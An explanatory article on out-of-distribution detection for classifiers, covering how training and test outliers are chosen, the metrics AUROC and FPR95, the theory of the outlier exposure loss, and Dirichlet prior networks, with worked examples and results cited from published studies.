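# Choosing the outliers a detector is trained on: withheld classes, withheld sensor channels and outlier exposure

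## Detectors, outliers and three-way splits

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Out-of-distribution detection picks out the inputs that the classifier's training gives it no good basis for classifying, so that a system can hand them to a person or fall back on a more cautious policy. Researchers have also studied this problem as anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition, with somewhat different test protocols. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that these fields share many ideas but developed largely separately.

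*Out-of-distribution detection in satellite image classification* (Gawlikowski, Kruspe and colleagues, 2021) uses about half a million small image patches from the Sentinel-2 satellites. Each patch has one of 17 land-cover labels: ten kinds of urban area, six kinds of non-urban land, and water. Suppose an engineer trains a network on only the ten urban classes and then gives it a patch of open water. None of the network's ten outputs stands for water, but it still produces ten probabilities that sum to one. The largest may be high, in which case the user sees water labelled as an urban area with high confidence. An out-of-distribution detector, added to the classifier, should flag the water patch before anyone relies on the label.

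### What counts as out-of-distribution

Gawlikowski, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *An Advanced Dirichlet Prior Network for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing*, describe in-distribution data as the data on which users expect the network's predictions to be accurate. Data that differ significantly from these are out-of-distribution, and a single such input is an outlier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that earlier work lacked a formal definition and offered one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors. Under their definition, a distribution is out-of-distribution if, for every fraction below one, some region of inputs and labels holds more than that fraction of its probability and practically none of the probability of the in-distribution data. For example, photographs of cars are out-of-distribution for a dataset of labelled animals.

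Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, so none of the model's labels is correct for them. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same, as when handwritten characters give way to typed ones. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes. Its example is a recognition system that encounters a bicycle, for which it has no category, or has to work at night, when the categories are familiar but performance is likely to drop. Satellite images routinely undergo covariate shift, and Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, list geography, sensors and seasons among the causes.

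Nobody disputes that a detector should flag a new class, since every label the classifier could give is wrong. Covariate shift is more contentious. Zhang and colleagues hold that a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog, and they count such images as in-distribution, although their formal definition, read literally, could exclude them if the training data contained no blurry pictures. Gawlikowski and colleagues want a detector to flag images from an unfamiliar sensor or continent, because a model trained on European cities, where skyscrapers are rare, may fail on Asian ones. Both positions are defensible. A classifier can get an image wrong even when the correct label hasn't changed, and users need to know whether to trust its prediction. But flagging a shifted image can then count as a success on one benchmark and a false alarm on another.

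Outliers also vary in how closely they resemble the in-distribution data. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near outliers. Their far outliers are digits, textures and scenery, which differ from CIFAR-10 in both subject and low-level image statistics. Dividing outliers by meaning is ambiguous for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so they sorted its outlier collections by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Near" outliers for ImageNet are therefore just the ones that were hard to detect, and explaining a poor result by their nearness would be circular.

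### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors consist of an outlier score and a threshold. The score is a number that should be higher for outliers than for in-distribution inputs, and the detector flags every input whose score reaches the threshold. Some researchers reverse the scale. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a high score to mark an input as in-distribution and sets the threshold low enough that most in-distribution data pass.

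The simplest score in common use comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A classifier with K classes computes K raw numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The maximum softmax probability is the probability a classifier assigns to the class it predicts. Subtracting it from one gives an outlier score. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the maximum is 0.94 and the outlier score is 0.06. With logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the maximum is 0.40 and the score is 0.60. The method uses an existing classifier and needs no retraining or outliers.

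The maximum softmax probability can help detect outliers because they tend to receive lower values than in-distribution inputs, even when both are high, but this is not guaranteed. Because the exponential function grows fast, small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities, and Hendrycks and Gimpel report that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that the score measures doubt about which known label fits rather than whether any label fits. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an airplane that happens to have a feature separating the two. Even so, they describe the maximum softmax probability as highly competitive with later scores, and it remains the usual point of comparison.

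### Three roles for the data

Training a detector on examples of outliers requires dividing the data into three roles. In-distribution data train the classifier in its normal task, training outliers are examples of what the detector should flag, and test outliers are used only to measure the result. In the land-cover example, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2021) used urban land as in-distribution data, non-urban land as training outliers and water as test outliers. Part of the in-distribution data also has to stay out of training, because the measurement needs normal inputs that the network has not seen. Zhang and colleagues add a small set of validation outliers for choosing a detector's settings, so that nobody tunes those settings on the test outliers.

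The training and test outliers must differ because a deployed detector will meet things that its designers did not foresee. If water appeared in both groups, the network could learn to recognise water as one more class, as in ordinary classification. Success on that test would not show that it could flag sea ice or a salt flat. In the first version of OpenOOD, some categories served as both training and test outliers, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, silently turned detection into a trivial classification problem.

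Studies differ in how strictly they separate the outliers used for training from those used for testing. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained on one collection, tested on others, and removed images that would have made the two groups overlap. OpenOOD v1.5 goes further and allows no shared categories. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) separates whole kinds of outlier, training on far outliers and testing on near ones, and vice versa. When the separation is loose, a good result may reflect little more than similarity between the two groups.

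### Where training outliers come from

The urban / non-urban land / water split uses withheld classes. The researcher withholds some of a labelled dataset's classes from the classifier, then uses some of them as training outliers and the rest as test outliers. Gawlikowski and colleagues divided a set of aerial photographs with 30 classes into three groups of ten, once by hand, based on whether the scenes were human-built, and five times at random. All the images come from the same source, so the detector is unlikely to identify outliers by differences in camera or file format. However, the classifier is trained on only a third of the available classes.

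Outliers can come from withheld sensor channels. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue channel, each a complete picture in shades of one colour. In the split red / green / blue, the classifier learns its classes from the red channel, the green channel supplies the training outliers and the blue channel supplies the test outliers. Every class and scene can appear in all three roles, so this is a pure covariate shift, and Gawlikowski and colleagues use it to imitate a change of sensor. They also withhold regions, assigning groups of cities on different continents to the three roles.

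A researcher can also leave the original dataset whole and bring in an outside collection. Hendrycks and colleagues paired classifiers of small images with 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied set of pictures from the web, and paired text classifiers with sentences from Wikipedia. In their method, called outlier exposure, the model learns to give uncertain outputs on the training outliers while it learns its normal task. Outside collections are plentiful for photographs and English text but not for every kind of data. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of industrial machines, where recordings of healthy machines are easy to gather but recordings of defective ones are scarce because defects are rare. Outside images also tend to differ from the in-distribution data in resolution, framing and processing as well as in subject. *OpenOOD* (2022) reports an objection from critics of early benchmarks,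 who argued that a detector could do well on such data by picking up superficial differences between datasets.

| Source of outliers | In-distribution | Training outliers | Test outliers | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld classes | Urban areas | Non-urban land | Water | Semantic |
| Withheld channels | Red | Green | Blue | Covariate |
| Outside collection | House numbers | Varied web images | Emojis, among others | Usually both |

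### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate when one input in a hundred is an outlier. Most researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers that the detector flags against the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags, at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a random outlier has a higher outlier score than a random in-distribution input.

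We can therefore calculate the AUROC by counting pairs. Say five city patches have outlier scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and four water patches have scores of 0.35, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.85. Pairing each water patch with each city patch gives 20 pairs. The water patch at 0.35 outscores three city patches, the one at 0.60 outscores four, and the other two outscore all five. The water patch has the higher score in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 85%.

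An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. Below 50%, the detector tends to score outliers as more normal than normal data. Reversing the score would turn 30% into 70%, but an engineer would know to do this only after seeing the test outliers, and the detector is meant to work without that knowledge. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that the AUROC is the same whether one treats outliers or normal inputs as the "positive" class, as long as one also reverses the score.

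The false positive rate at 95%, usually written FPR95 or FPR@95, describes the detector at one threshold, and it does depend on that choice. Take a larger test, with 100 city patches and 100 water patches, and two possible thresholds:

| Threshold | City patches flagged | Water patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| High | 5 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The same detector, with the same scores, has a different false positive rate depending on which class is treated as positive. If outliers are the positive class, the low threshold applies, which flags 95% of the water patches. It also flags 40 city patches, so the false positive rate is 40%. This rate measures false alarms. If normal inputs are the positive class, the high threshold applies, which accepts 95% of the city patches. It also accepts 20 water patches, so the false positive rate is 20%, and here it measures missed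 outliers.

Both versions of FPR95 are widely used under the same name. Hendrycks and colleagues fix the share of outliers caught at 95%. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, instead fix the share of normal inputs accepted, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still follows that convention. OpenOOD treated normal inputs as positive in its first version and outliers as positive in version 1.5. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn that these are different metrics and that some papers never state which one they report. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) adds that papers which cite one another switch between the two without explanation.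 Comparing FPR95 figures from two papers therefore means little without checking which share each paper fixed.

The two versions also require different data. An engineer can find the threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs before deployment, using only in-distribution data. Finding the threshold that catches 95% of outliers requires the outliers themselves, and the threshold changes with each new set of them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend setting one threshold, on either in-distribution data or separate validation outliers, and keeping it for every test. The AUROC does not depend on a chosen threshold, so a high value does not show that anyone could have chosen a good one in advance.

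### Three views on training outliers

Researchers disagree about which outliers, if any, a detector should see in training. Some favour a broad, varied collection, arguing that it gives the detector general cues that carry over to unseen outliers. Others favour targeted outliers, chosen or constructed to lie close to the in-distribution data, because that is where the detector has to draw its boundary. A third group would build the detector from in-distribution data alone, arguing that the possible outliers are endless and that any sample ties the detector to the kinds someone thought to include.

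## What a detector learns from the outliers it is shown

Whether broad outliers, targeted outliers or none work best depends on what a network learns from outliers during training. With outlier exposure, an ideal network with unlimited data learns exactly how common an input is among the in-distribution data relative to the training outliers. That relative frequency is a good guide to whether an input is out-of-distribution only where at least one of the two sets has plenty of examples.

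### The outlier exposure loss

A classifier normally trains by minimising cross-entropy, which for one labelled input is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class. Training outliers have no correct class. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore give them a uniform target, with probability 1/K for each of the K classes, and add a second cross-entropy term:

L = E_in[ −log f_y(x) ] + λ · E_out[ −(1/K) Σ_k log f_k(x) ]

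Here f_k(x) is the probability the network assigns to class k for input x. E_in is an average over labelled in-distribution data, and E_out is an average over training outliers. With ten classes, the outlier term is smallest, at 2.30, when every class gets a probability of 0.1. If the network assigns 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the other nine, the term rises to 4.15.

The weight λ sets how much the outliers count in the training loss. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, values that barely changed classification accuracy. After training, the outlier score is one minus the network's maximum softmax probability, and computing it requires no more outliers.

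### The ideal output for one input

Suppose the network is flexible enough to produce any probabilities at any input. Its best output at x then depends only on the data found there. Let p(x) be the density of the in-distribution data at x, q(x) the density of the training outliers, and p(y|x) the chance that an in-distribution input at x has label y. The contribution of x to the loss is:

−Σ_k [ p(x) p(k|x) + λ q(x)/K ] log f_k(x)

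An expression of this form is smallest when the probabilities f_k are proportional to the weights in square brackets. The weights add up to p(x) + λq(x), and dividing by that sum gives the optimum:

f_y(x) = s(x) p(y|x) + (1 − s(x))/K, where s(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + λq(x))

The output is thus a weighted average of the correct class probabilities and the uniform distribution. The share s(x) is the probability that an input at x came from the in-distribution data, in a mixture with λ outliers for every in-distribution input. The table shows the result for ten classes, λ = 0.5 and an input whose class is unambiguous.

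| Density of training outliers at x | s | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 |
| Equal to in-distribution density | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 10 times in-distribution density | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 100 times in-distribution density | 0.02 | 0.12 |

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proved this result and pointed out that the top probability depends on both the density ratio and how clearly the input belongs to one class. An in-distribution image that could equally well belong to either of two classes has a top probability of 0.50, even in a region with no training outliers. An unambiguous image's top probability falls that low only where training outliers are 2.5 times as dense as normal data.

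Their thought experiment is an extreme case of this. A network has to tell from a photograph which country issued a one-euro coin, and its training outliers are pictures of poker chips. Only one side of the coin differs from country to country. For a photograph of the other side, the best possible classifier gives every country the same probability. Outlier exposure trains the network to give the same output for a poker chip. The detector therefore cannot separate the two, although telling coins from chips is easy.

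### Other losses, nearly the same ratio

Several methods that look quite different have ideal outputs that depend on the same quantities. The most direct is a binary discriminator, a network trained to tell in-distribution data from training outliers. With λ as the outlier weight, its ideal output is s(x). Another method adds one class to the classifier for all the outliers, and the ideal probability of that class is 1 − s(x). Bitterwolf and colleagues also analysed energy-based detection, which computes an energy, −log Σ_k exp(z_k), from the logits and trains it to be low on normal inputs and high on outliers. The ideal energy is a linear function of s(x).

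More recent work still uses these forms. *AP-OOD* trains a distance d with binary cross-entropy, treating exp(−d²) as the probability that an input is in-distribution, so the ideal distance is again a function of the density ratio. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, trains both an extra class and outlier exposure on the same outliers. It treats the extra class as a kind of upper bound for cases where the outliers are known in advance, and outlier exposure as a way to learn cues that carry over to unseen outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues' analysis suggests a smaller difference between the two methods. The extra class's score depends only on the density ratio, while the outlier exposure score also depends on the classifier's uncertainty, which makes it somewhat less dependent on the outliers chosen.

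Their experiments support the similarity. They compared the methods on five combinations of in-distribution data and training outliers, using the same architecture and training schedule within each combination wherever they trained the models themselves. An ordinary classifier averaged an FPR95 of 60.8%, compared with 19.5% for outlier exposure, 19.3% for an extra class, and 18.9% for a discriminator that shared its network with the classifier. Sharing the network helped. On CIFAR-10, with a large set of web photographs as training outliers, a separate discriminator averaged 23.5% and the shared one 19.6%. But the averages for the three losses were within a percentage point of each other, and all were more than 41 points below that of ordinary training. For someone training a detector, the choice of outliers deserves more attention than the choice among these losses.

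### Where the loss gives no guidance

The loss weights each input x in proportion to p(x) + λq(x). Where the densities p and q are both close to zero, the network can output anything with almost no effect on the loss. It extrapolates there, and its output depends on its architecture and on what it learned from other regions. An unforeseen outlier is likely to fall where both densities are this low.

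Bitterwolf and colleagues demonstrated this using images of uniform random noise as training outliers. This noise has the same density everywhere, so an ideal discriminator between CIFAR-10 and noise ranks images only by their in-distribution density. An ideal generative model, which estimates that density directly, should rank them identically. The table gives the AUROC for each model.

| Test outliers | Discriminator against noise | Variational autoencoder (density model) |
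|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | 71% | 21% |
| Classrooms | 35% | 83% |
| Average of seven sets, without uniform noise | 46% | 58% |

Both methods separate noise from photographs perfectly. On real images their results differ widely, and each method does far worse than guessing on one of the sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the differences to random fluctuation. Random noise almost never resembles a real image, so training against it does not control how the network behaves on other real images.

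### A one-dimensional example

A case with a single measurement makes it possible to calculate what the choice of outliers does. Let the in-distribution data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and let the training outliers follow N(3,1). The logarithm of the density ratio is then a straight line:

log(q(x)/p(x)) = −(x − 3)²/2 + x²/2 = 3x − 4.5

The outlier score increases with x. For test outliers from N(m,1), the difference between a random outlier and a random in-distribution value has mean m and variance 2. The AUROC is therefore Φ(m/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). It is 98.3% for m = 3 but only 1.7% for m = −3, because this detector gives lower outlier scores to smaller values of x.

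If half the training outliers come from N(3,1) and half from N(−3,1), the ratio q/p becomes proportional to cosh(3x), which grows with distance from zero in either direction. The detector therefore ranks inputs by |x|, and its AUROC is a² + (1 − a)², where a = Φ(m/√2).

| Test outliers | Training outliers from N(3,1) | Training outliers on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| N(3,1) | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| N(6,1) | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
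| N(−3,1) | 1.7% | 96.7% |

The one-sided detector does better on outliers at 6, which were not in its training data, than on outliers at 3, which were. A researcher who tested it only at 3 and 6 might conclude that it generalises well. It fails at −3 for two reasons. Near −3, in-distribution data are rare but training outliers are far rarer, so the ratio correctly favours the in-distribution side. Further left, there are practically no data of either kind, and the straight line continues.

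A detector can rank inputs by |x| without training on outliers. One that used only the density of N(0,1) would do so and reach 96.7% on either side. Compared with that detector, one trained on one-sided outliers scores 1.6 percentage points higher on the right and 95 lower on the left. This comparison makes detectors built without outliers look better than they would on photographs, whose density is harder to estimate than a bell curve's, as the autoencoder's 58% indicates.

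Training on outliers from both sides doesn't solve the problem either once the data have more than one coordinate. If a second coordinate follows N(0,1) in both the in-distribution data and all the training outliers, the density ratio ignores it. Test outliers that match the in-distribution data in the first coordinate but are centred on 3 in the second then get an AUROC of exactly 50%. A CIFAR image has 3,072 coordinates, and no collection of outliers varies in every direction that could matter.

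### Cues that satisfy the loss by accident

Images have so many coordinates that two collections usually differ in several ways at once. A detector can bring its training loss close to the minimum by using any feature that separates the training outliers from the in-distribution data, even one unrelated to what makes an input unfamiliar. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that if the two sets are shrunk to the same size with different interpolation methods, a discriminator can reach 100% training accuracy from the traces these methods leave in the pixels, and then fail to generalise to the test outliers.

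Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar problem when they used images distorted with noise as training outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. In their text experiments, detection improved significantly when they first processed the outlier text to resemble the in-distribution text. They explain that without this step, the network may use simple cues to tell which set a sentence came from. Gawlikowski and colleagues kept each of their main satellite and aerial experiments within a single dataset. In a separate test that combined three datasets, they found that image resolution significantly influenced detection.

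Outliers that are too easy to recognise can do the same damage without any processing error. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 discriminator with photographs of house numbers as its only outliers. Its FPR95 was 0% on new house numbers, 96% on classrooms and 100% on uniform noise. A discriminator trained on 80 Million Tiny Images scored 2% on classrooms and 0% on noise. Combining the house-number discriminator with the classifier's confidence lowered the FPR95 on noise to 0%, but the same combination for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, stayed at 100%. Either result would have been hard to predict from the training data.

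Keeping training and test outliers apart helps stop the "dataset-specific signatures" described in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* from inflating the AUROC, but a network can still learn them. Withholding classes from a single collection leaves fewer of these signatures to learn. Shen and colleagues did this with 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and 800 others as training outliers. Some misleading cues remain, however. For instance, if urban scenes are the in-distribution data, non-urban land the training outliers and water the test outliers, a network might learn to recognise non-urban land by its vegetation. Open water has no vegetation, so by that cue it would count as urban.

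The case for broad outliers depends on a detector learning mostly general cues. Li and colleagues object that the features separating normal data from outliers vary between sets of outliers. The loss is compatible with both positions because general and accidental cues can both reduce it. Which kind a network learns depends on the data and on which patterns are easiest for it to fit.

### Dirichlet prior networks

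As the coin example shows, outlier exposure uses one number for both doubt about which class fits and doubt about whether the input is familiar. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, set out to separate the two. An ordinary classifier outputs one list of class probabilities, while their Dirichlet prior network outputs a distribution over such lists. This distribution should be narrow and centred on equal probabilities for the common side of a coin, but wide for a poker chip, so that many different lists remain plausible.

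The Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter for each class, its concentration α_k. Its density for a list of probabilities μ₁ to μ_K is proportional to:

μ₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × μ_K^(α_K − 1)

The sum of the concentrations, α₀, is called the precision or total evidence. For a given average, a larger α₀ makes the distribution narrower. If all the concentrations equal 1, every list of probabilities is equally likely.

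The network's logits are the logarithms of the Dirichlet concentrations, so α_k = exp(z_k). The average probability of class k under the distribution is α_k/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the concentrations, and this equals the softmax output. Any softmax classifier therefore defines a Dirichlet distribution, but ordinary training does not determine α₀, which controls the distribution's width. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give concentrations of 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, with a total of 58.3. Subtracting 5 from each logit reduces the total to 0.39, but the top probability remains 0.94 and the cross-entropy does not change. In energy-based detection, this total is the exponential of minus the energy. Setting α₀ requires a further loss, which uses the training outliers.

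### Forward and reverse losses

Malinin and Gales gave each training input a target distribution. With three classes, typical target concentrations are (101, 1, 1) for an in-distribution input of the first class and (1, 1, 1) for an outlier. Their 2018 loss measures the gap between target and output with the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(target‖output). For distributions A and B, KL(A‖B) is the average of log(A/B) over values drawn from A, and it is large if B gives little probability to something common under A.

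Malinin and Gales identified a flaw in their own forward loss in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019). Suppose that in-distribution inputs at some x belong equally often to the first and the second class. Half the targets are then concentrated on one class and half on the other. Under the forward loss, the output has to cover both, which a single Dirichlet distribution can do only by spreading out, with very low total evidence. The reverse loss, KL(output‖target), has its optimum at the average of the target concentrations, (51, 51, 1). Working out both optima for these targets gives the following totals.

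| Ideal total evidence | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, class certain | 103 | 103 |
| In-distribution, two classes equally likely | 0.73 | 103 |
| Training outlier | 3 | 3 |

A network trained with the forward loss assigns less evidence to an ambiguous but normal input than to an outlier. It also classifies less accurately. On CIFAR-10, Malinin and Gales report error rates of 14.7% with the forward loss alone, 7.5% with the reverse loss and 8.0% for an ordinary network.

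How well a detector separates outliers depends on the score it uses as well as the loss it is trained with. Malinin and Gales (2018) added strong noise to images of handwritten digits and used characters from other alphabets as test outliers. An ordinary network's AUROC, scored by the entropy of its class probabilities, fell from 98.8% to 58.4%. The prior network stayed at 99.8% when scored by differential entropy, which measures how evenly the Dirichlet distribution spreads. The same network reached only 22.3% when scored by mutual information, which measures how much lists of class probabilities drawn from that distribution disagree.

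Where normal data and training outliers overlap, the reverse loss averages their targets too. If the outliers have weight γ, the ideal total evidence is K + 100s(x), with s(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + γq(x)), where K is the number of classes and p and q are the densities of the normal data and the outliers. Outlier exposure gives the same density ratio, but here it is kept separate from uncertainty about the class. A Dirichlet prior network can therefore in principle distinguish a familiar input of uncertain class, such as the common side of a coin, from an unfamiliar object, such as a poker chip. It still learns what is unfamiliar by comparing the normal data with the training outliers.

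### DPN-RS

In practice the reverse loss does not separate the two kinds of doubt as cleanly as it should. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2020) reports that normal inputs which the network misclassifies tend to get lower total evidence, which makes them resemble outliers. The paper proposes pushing the evidence for outliers far below that of the flat distribution. Concentrations of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) put most of the density near the corners, where one class has almost all the probability, without favouring any corner. Lists of class probabilities drawn from this distribution differ strongly, and its mutual information is 0.84. The mutual information is 0.1 for (3, 3, 3) and 0.03 for (10, 10, 10), so an outlier with concentrations of (3, 3, 3) would be much harder to tell from an ambiguous normal input with (10,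 10, 10).

Gawlikowski and colleagues adapted this loss to satellite and aerial images in 2022 and called the result DPN-RS. It requires no target concentrations. It controls the evidence through a regulariser, an extra term in the loss, which averages a squashed version of the logits:

r(x) = (1/K) Σ_k sigmoid(z_k), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 as a logit goes from strongly negative to strongly positive. Nandy and colleagues chose it because it is bounded. Rewarding the total evidence directly would let the network lower its loss without limit by increasing the logits, until the classification term had little effect.

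Each training batch consists half of in-distribution data and half of training outliers. The network computes the logits, the softmax probabilities and r(x) for every input, and then applies one of two losses:

In-distribution: −log f_y(x) − λ_in r(x)

Training outliers: −(1/K) Σ_k log f_k(x) − λ_out r(x)

Gawlikowski and colleagues give the two weights opposite signs, setting λ_in to 0.5 and λ_out to 1/K − 0.5, which is −0.4 for ten classes. Minimising the loss therefore raises the logits on normal inputs and lowers them on outliers. The outlier loss as a whole has weight γ = 1. At test time the detector can score inputs by total evidence, mutual information, entropy or maximum softmax probability.

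Without the regulariser, this is the outlier exposure loss with λ = 1. The regulariser compares the same densities a second time, adding −(0.5p(x) − 0.4q(x)) r(x) to the loss at an input x when there are ten classes. Adding the same number to every logit changes r(x) but not the class probabilities, so an ideal network can adjust the evidence independently of those probabilities. It makes the evidence as high as it can where q is less than 1.25 times p, and as low as it can where q is greater. A real network changes more gradually between high and low evidence.

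Gawlikowski and colleagues argue that the training outliers serve only to teach the network a boundary around the in-distribution data, and that the trained network "can handle any OOD data". If European cities are the in-distribution data and African cities the training outliers, they expect the network to handle Asian cities too. The loss does not guarantee this. It lowers the evidence where training outliers outnumber normal data, and elsewhere the network extrapolates. In the one-dimensional example, outliers at 3 created a boundary on the right and none on the left. Similarly, African cities would teach the network to detect how they differ from European ones, but Asian cities may differ in other ways.

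## The case for broad and varied outliers

Supporters of broad outliers accept that nobody can list everything a deployed detector will encounter. They expect a large, realistic and varied collection to teach a network general cues to unfamiliarity that carry over to outliers it has never seen. The training loss cannot guarantee this, so the case rests on experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the founding ones in 2018 and argued that real, diverse data are enough. Until then, researchers commonly assumed that training outliers had to be synthetic or carefully selected to lie close to the in-distribution data.

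### The 2018 experiments

They fine-tuned ordinary trained classifiers, continuing the training for a short time with the outlier term added to the loss. As training outliers, they used 80 Million Tiny Images for small images, Wikipedia sentences for text, and ImageNet-22K, a collection with about 22,000 classes, for larger photographs.

Hendrycks and colleagues then tested each classifier on eight to ten sets of outliers, separate from the training outliers. Some earlier methods had been tuned separately for each test set, which requires knowing the outliers in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues instead fixed the outlier weight λ early on, using validation outliers such as random noise and normal images cut into 16 patches and shuffled.

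The table gives averages over the test sets and ten runs. The false positive rates measure false alarms at the thresholds that catch 95% of image outliers and 90% of text outliers.

| In-distribution data | False positive rate, ordinary | With outlier exposure | AUROC, ordinary | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
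| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| Newsgroup posts | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Questions | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Detection improved on every task, while the CIFAR-10 network's error rate rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training a network with outliers from the start took more computation but lowered the error rate to 4.26% and the false positive rate to 6.2%.

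Outlier exposure also helped models that are not classifiers. PixelCNN++, which estimates how probable an image is, assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images it had learned from, giving an AUROC of 15.8%. Outlier exposure raised that to 75.8%. For a language model that predicts text word by word, it cut the false positive rate from 48.5% to 1.0%.

The image averages include artificial test sets, such as random noise and computer-drawn blobs, which are easy to detect after fine-tuning. Without these sets, fine-tuning lowers the average false positive rate from 40.3% to 14.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.0% to 53.3% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 detector still flags more than half of normal images, so it is of little practical use.

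Results on individual test sets varied even more.

| Classifier | Test outliers | False positive rate, ordinary | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 28.8% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 67.3% | 11.6% |

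Detection of near outliers mostly improved least. Training the Places365 classifier on outliers from 22,000 classes, mostly of objects, did not improve its detection of an unfamiliar kind of scene. Tiny ImageNet was the exception, but its test and training outliers were different classes from the same parent collection. These results fit the view that cues carry over to new classes, but they also suggest that the cues carry over best to images that resemble the training outliers.

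### Diversity, size and realism

Hendrycks and colleagues varied the outlier collection to find out what makes one useful. They reported some of these results as AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common outliers are. These tests had one outlier for every five normal inputs, so random guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%.

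| Training outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 classes from CIFAR-100 | 78.5% |
| 30 classes from CIFAR-100 | 85.1% |
| 50 classes from CIFAR-100 | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Going from 10 to 30 classes helped considerably, but adding more hardly helped. The first and last rows come from the main experiment, where CIFAR-100 was one of the test sets, so they are only roughly comparable with the other rows. Still, the higher figure for Tiny Images suggests that the plateau reflects the limits of CIFAR-100 rather than a general limit of 30 classes.

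More classes may also have meant more images in this test. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, varied the two separately, using a CIFAR-100 classifier and shrunken ImageNet photographs as outliers. Detection stayed fairly stable when they used fewer images but kept all 1,000 outlier categories. It became significantly worse with every method they tried when they reduced the number of categories and kept the number of images fixed at a tenth of the collection. This is stronger evidence for diversity than the 2018 test.

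In the 2018 experiments, too, using only 50,000 of the Tiny Images worked almost as well as using many more. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images, but in only ten classes, and using them as outliers to train a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved detection over the ordinary classifier. Realism mattered too, since normal images distorted with noise had failed as training outliers.

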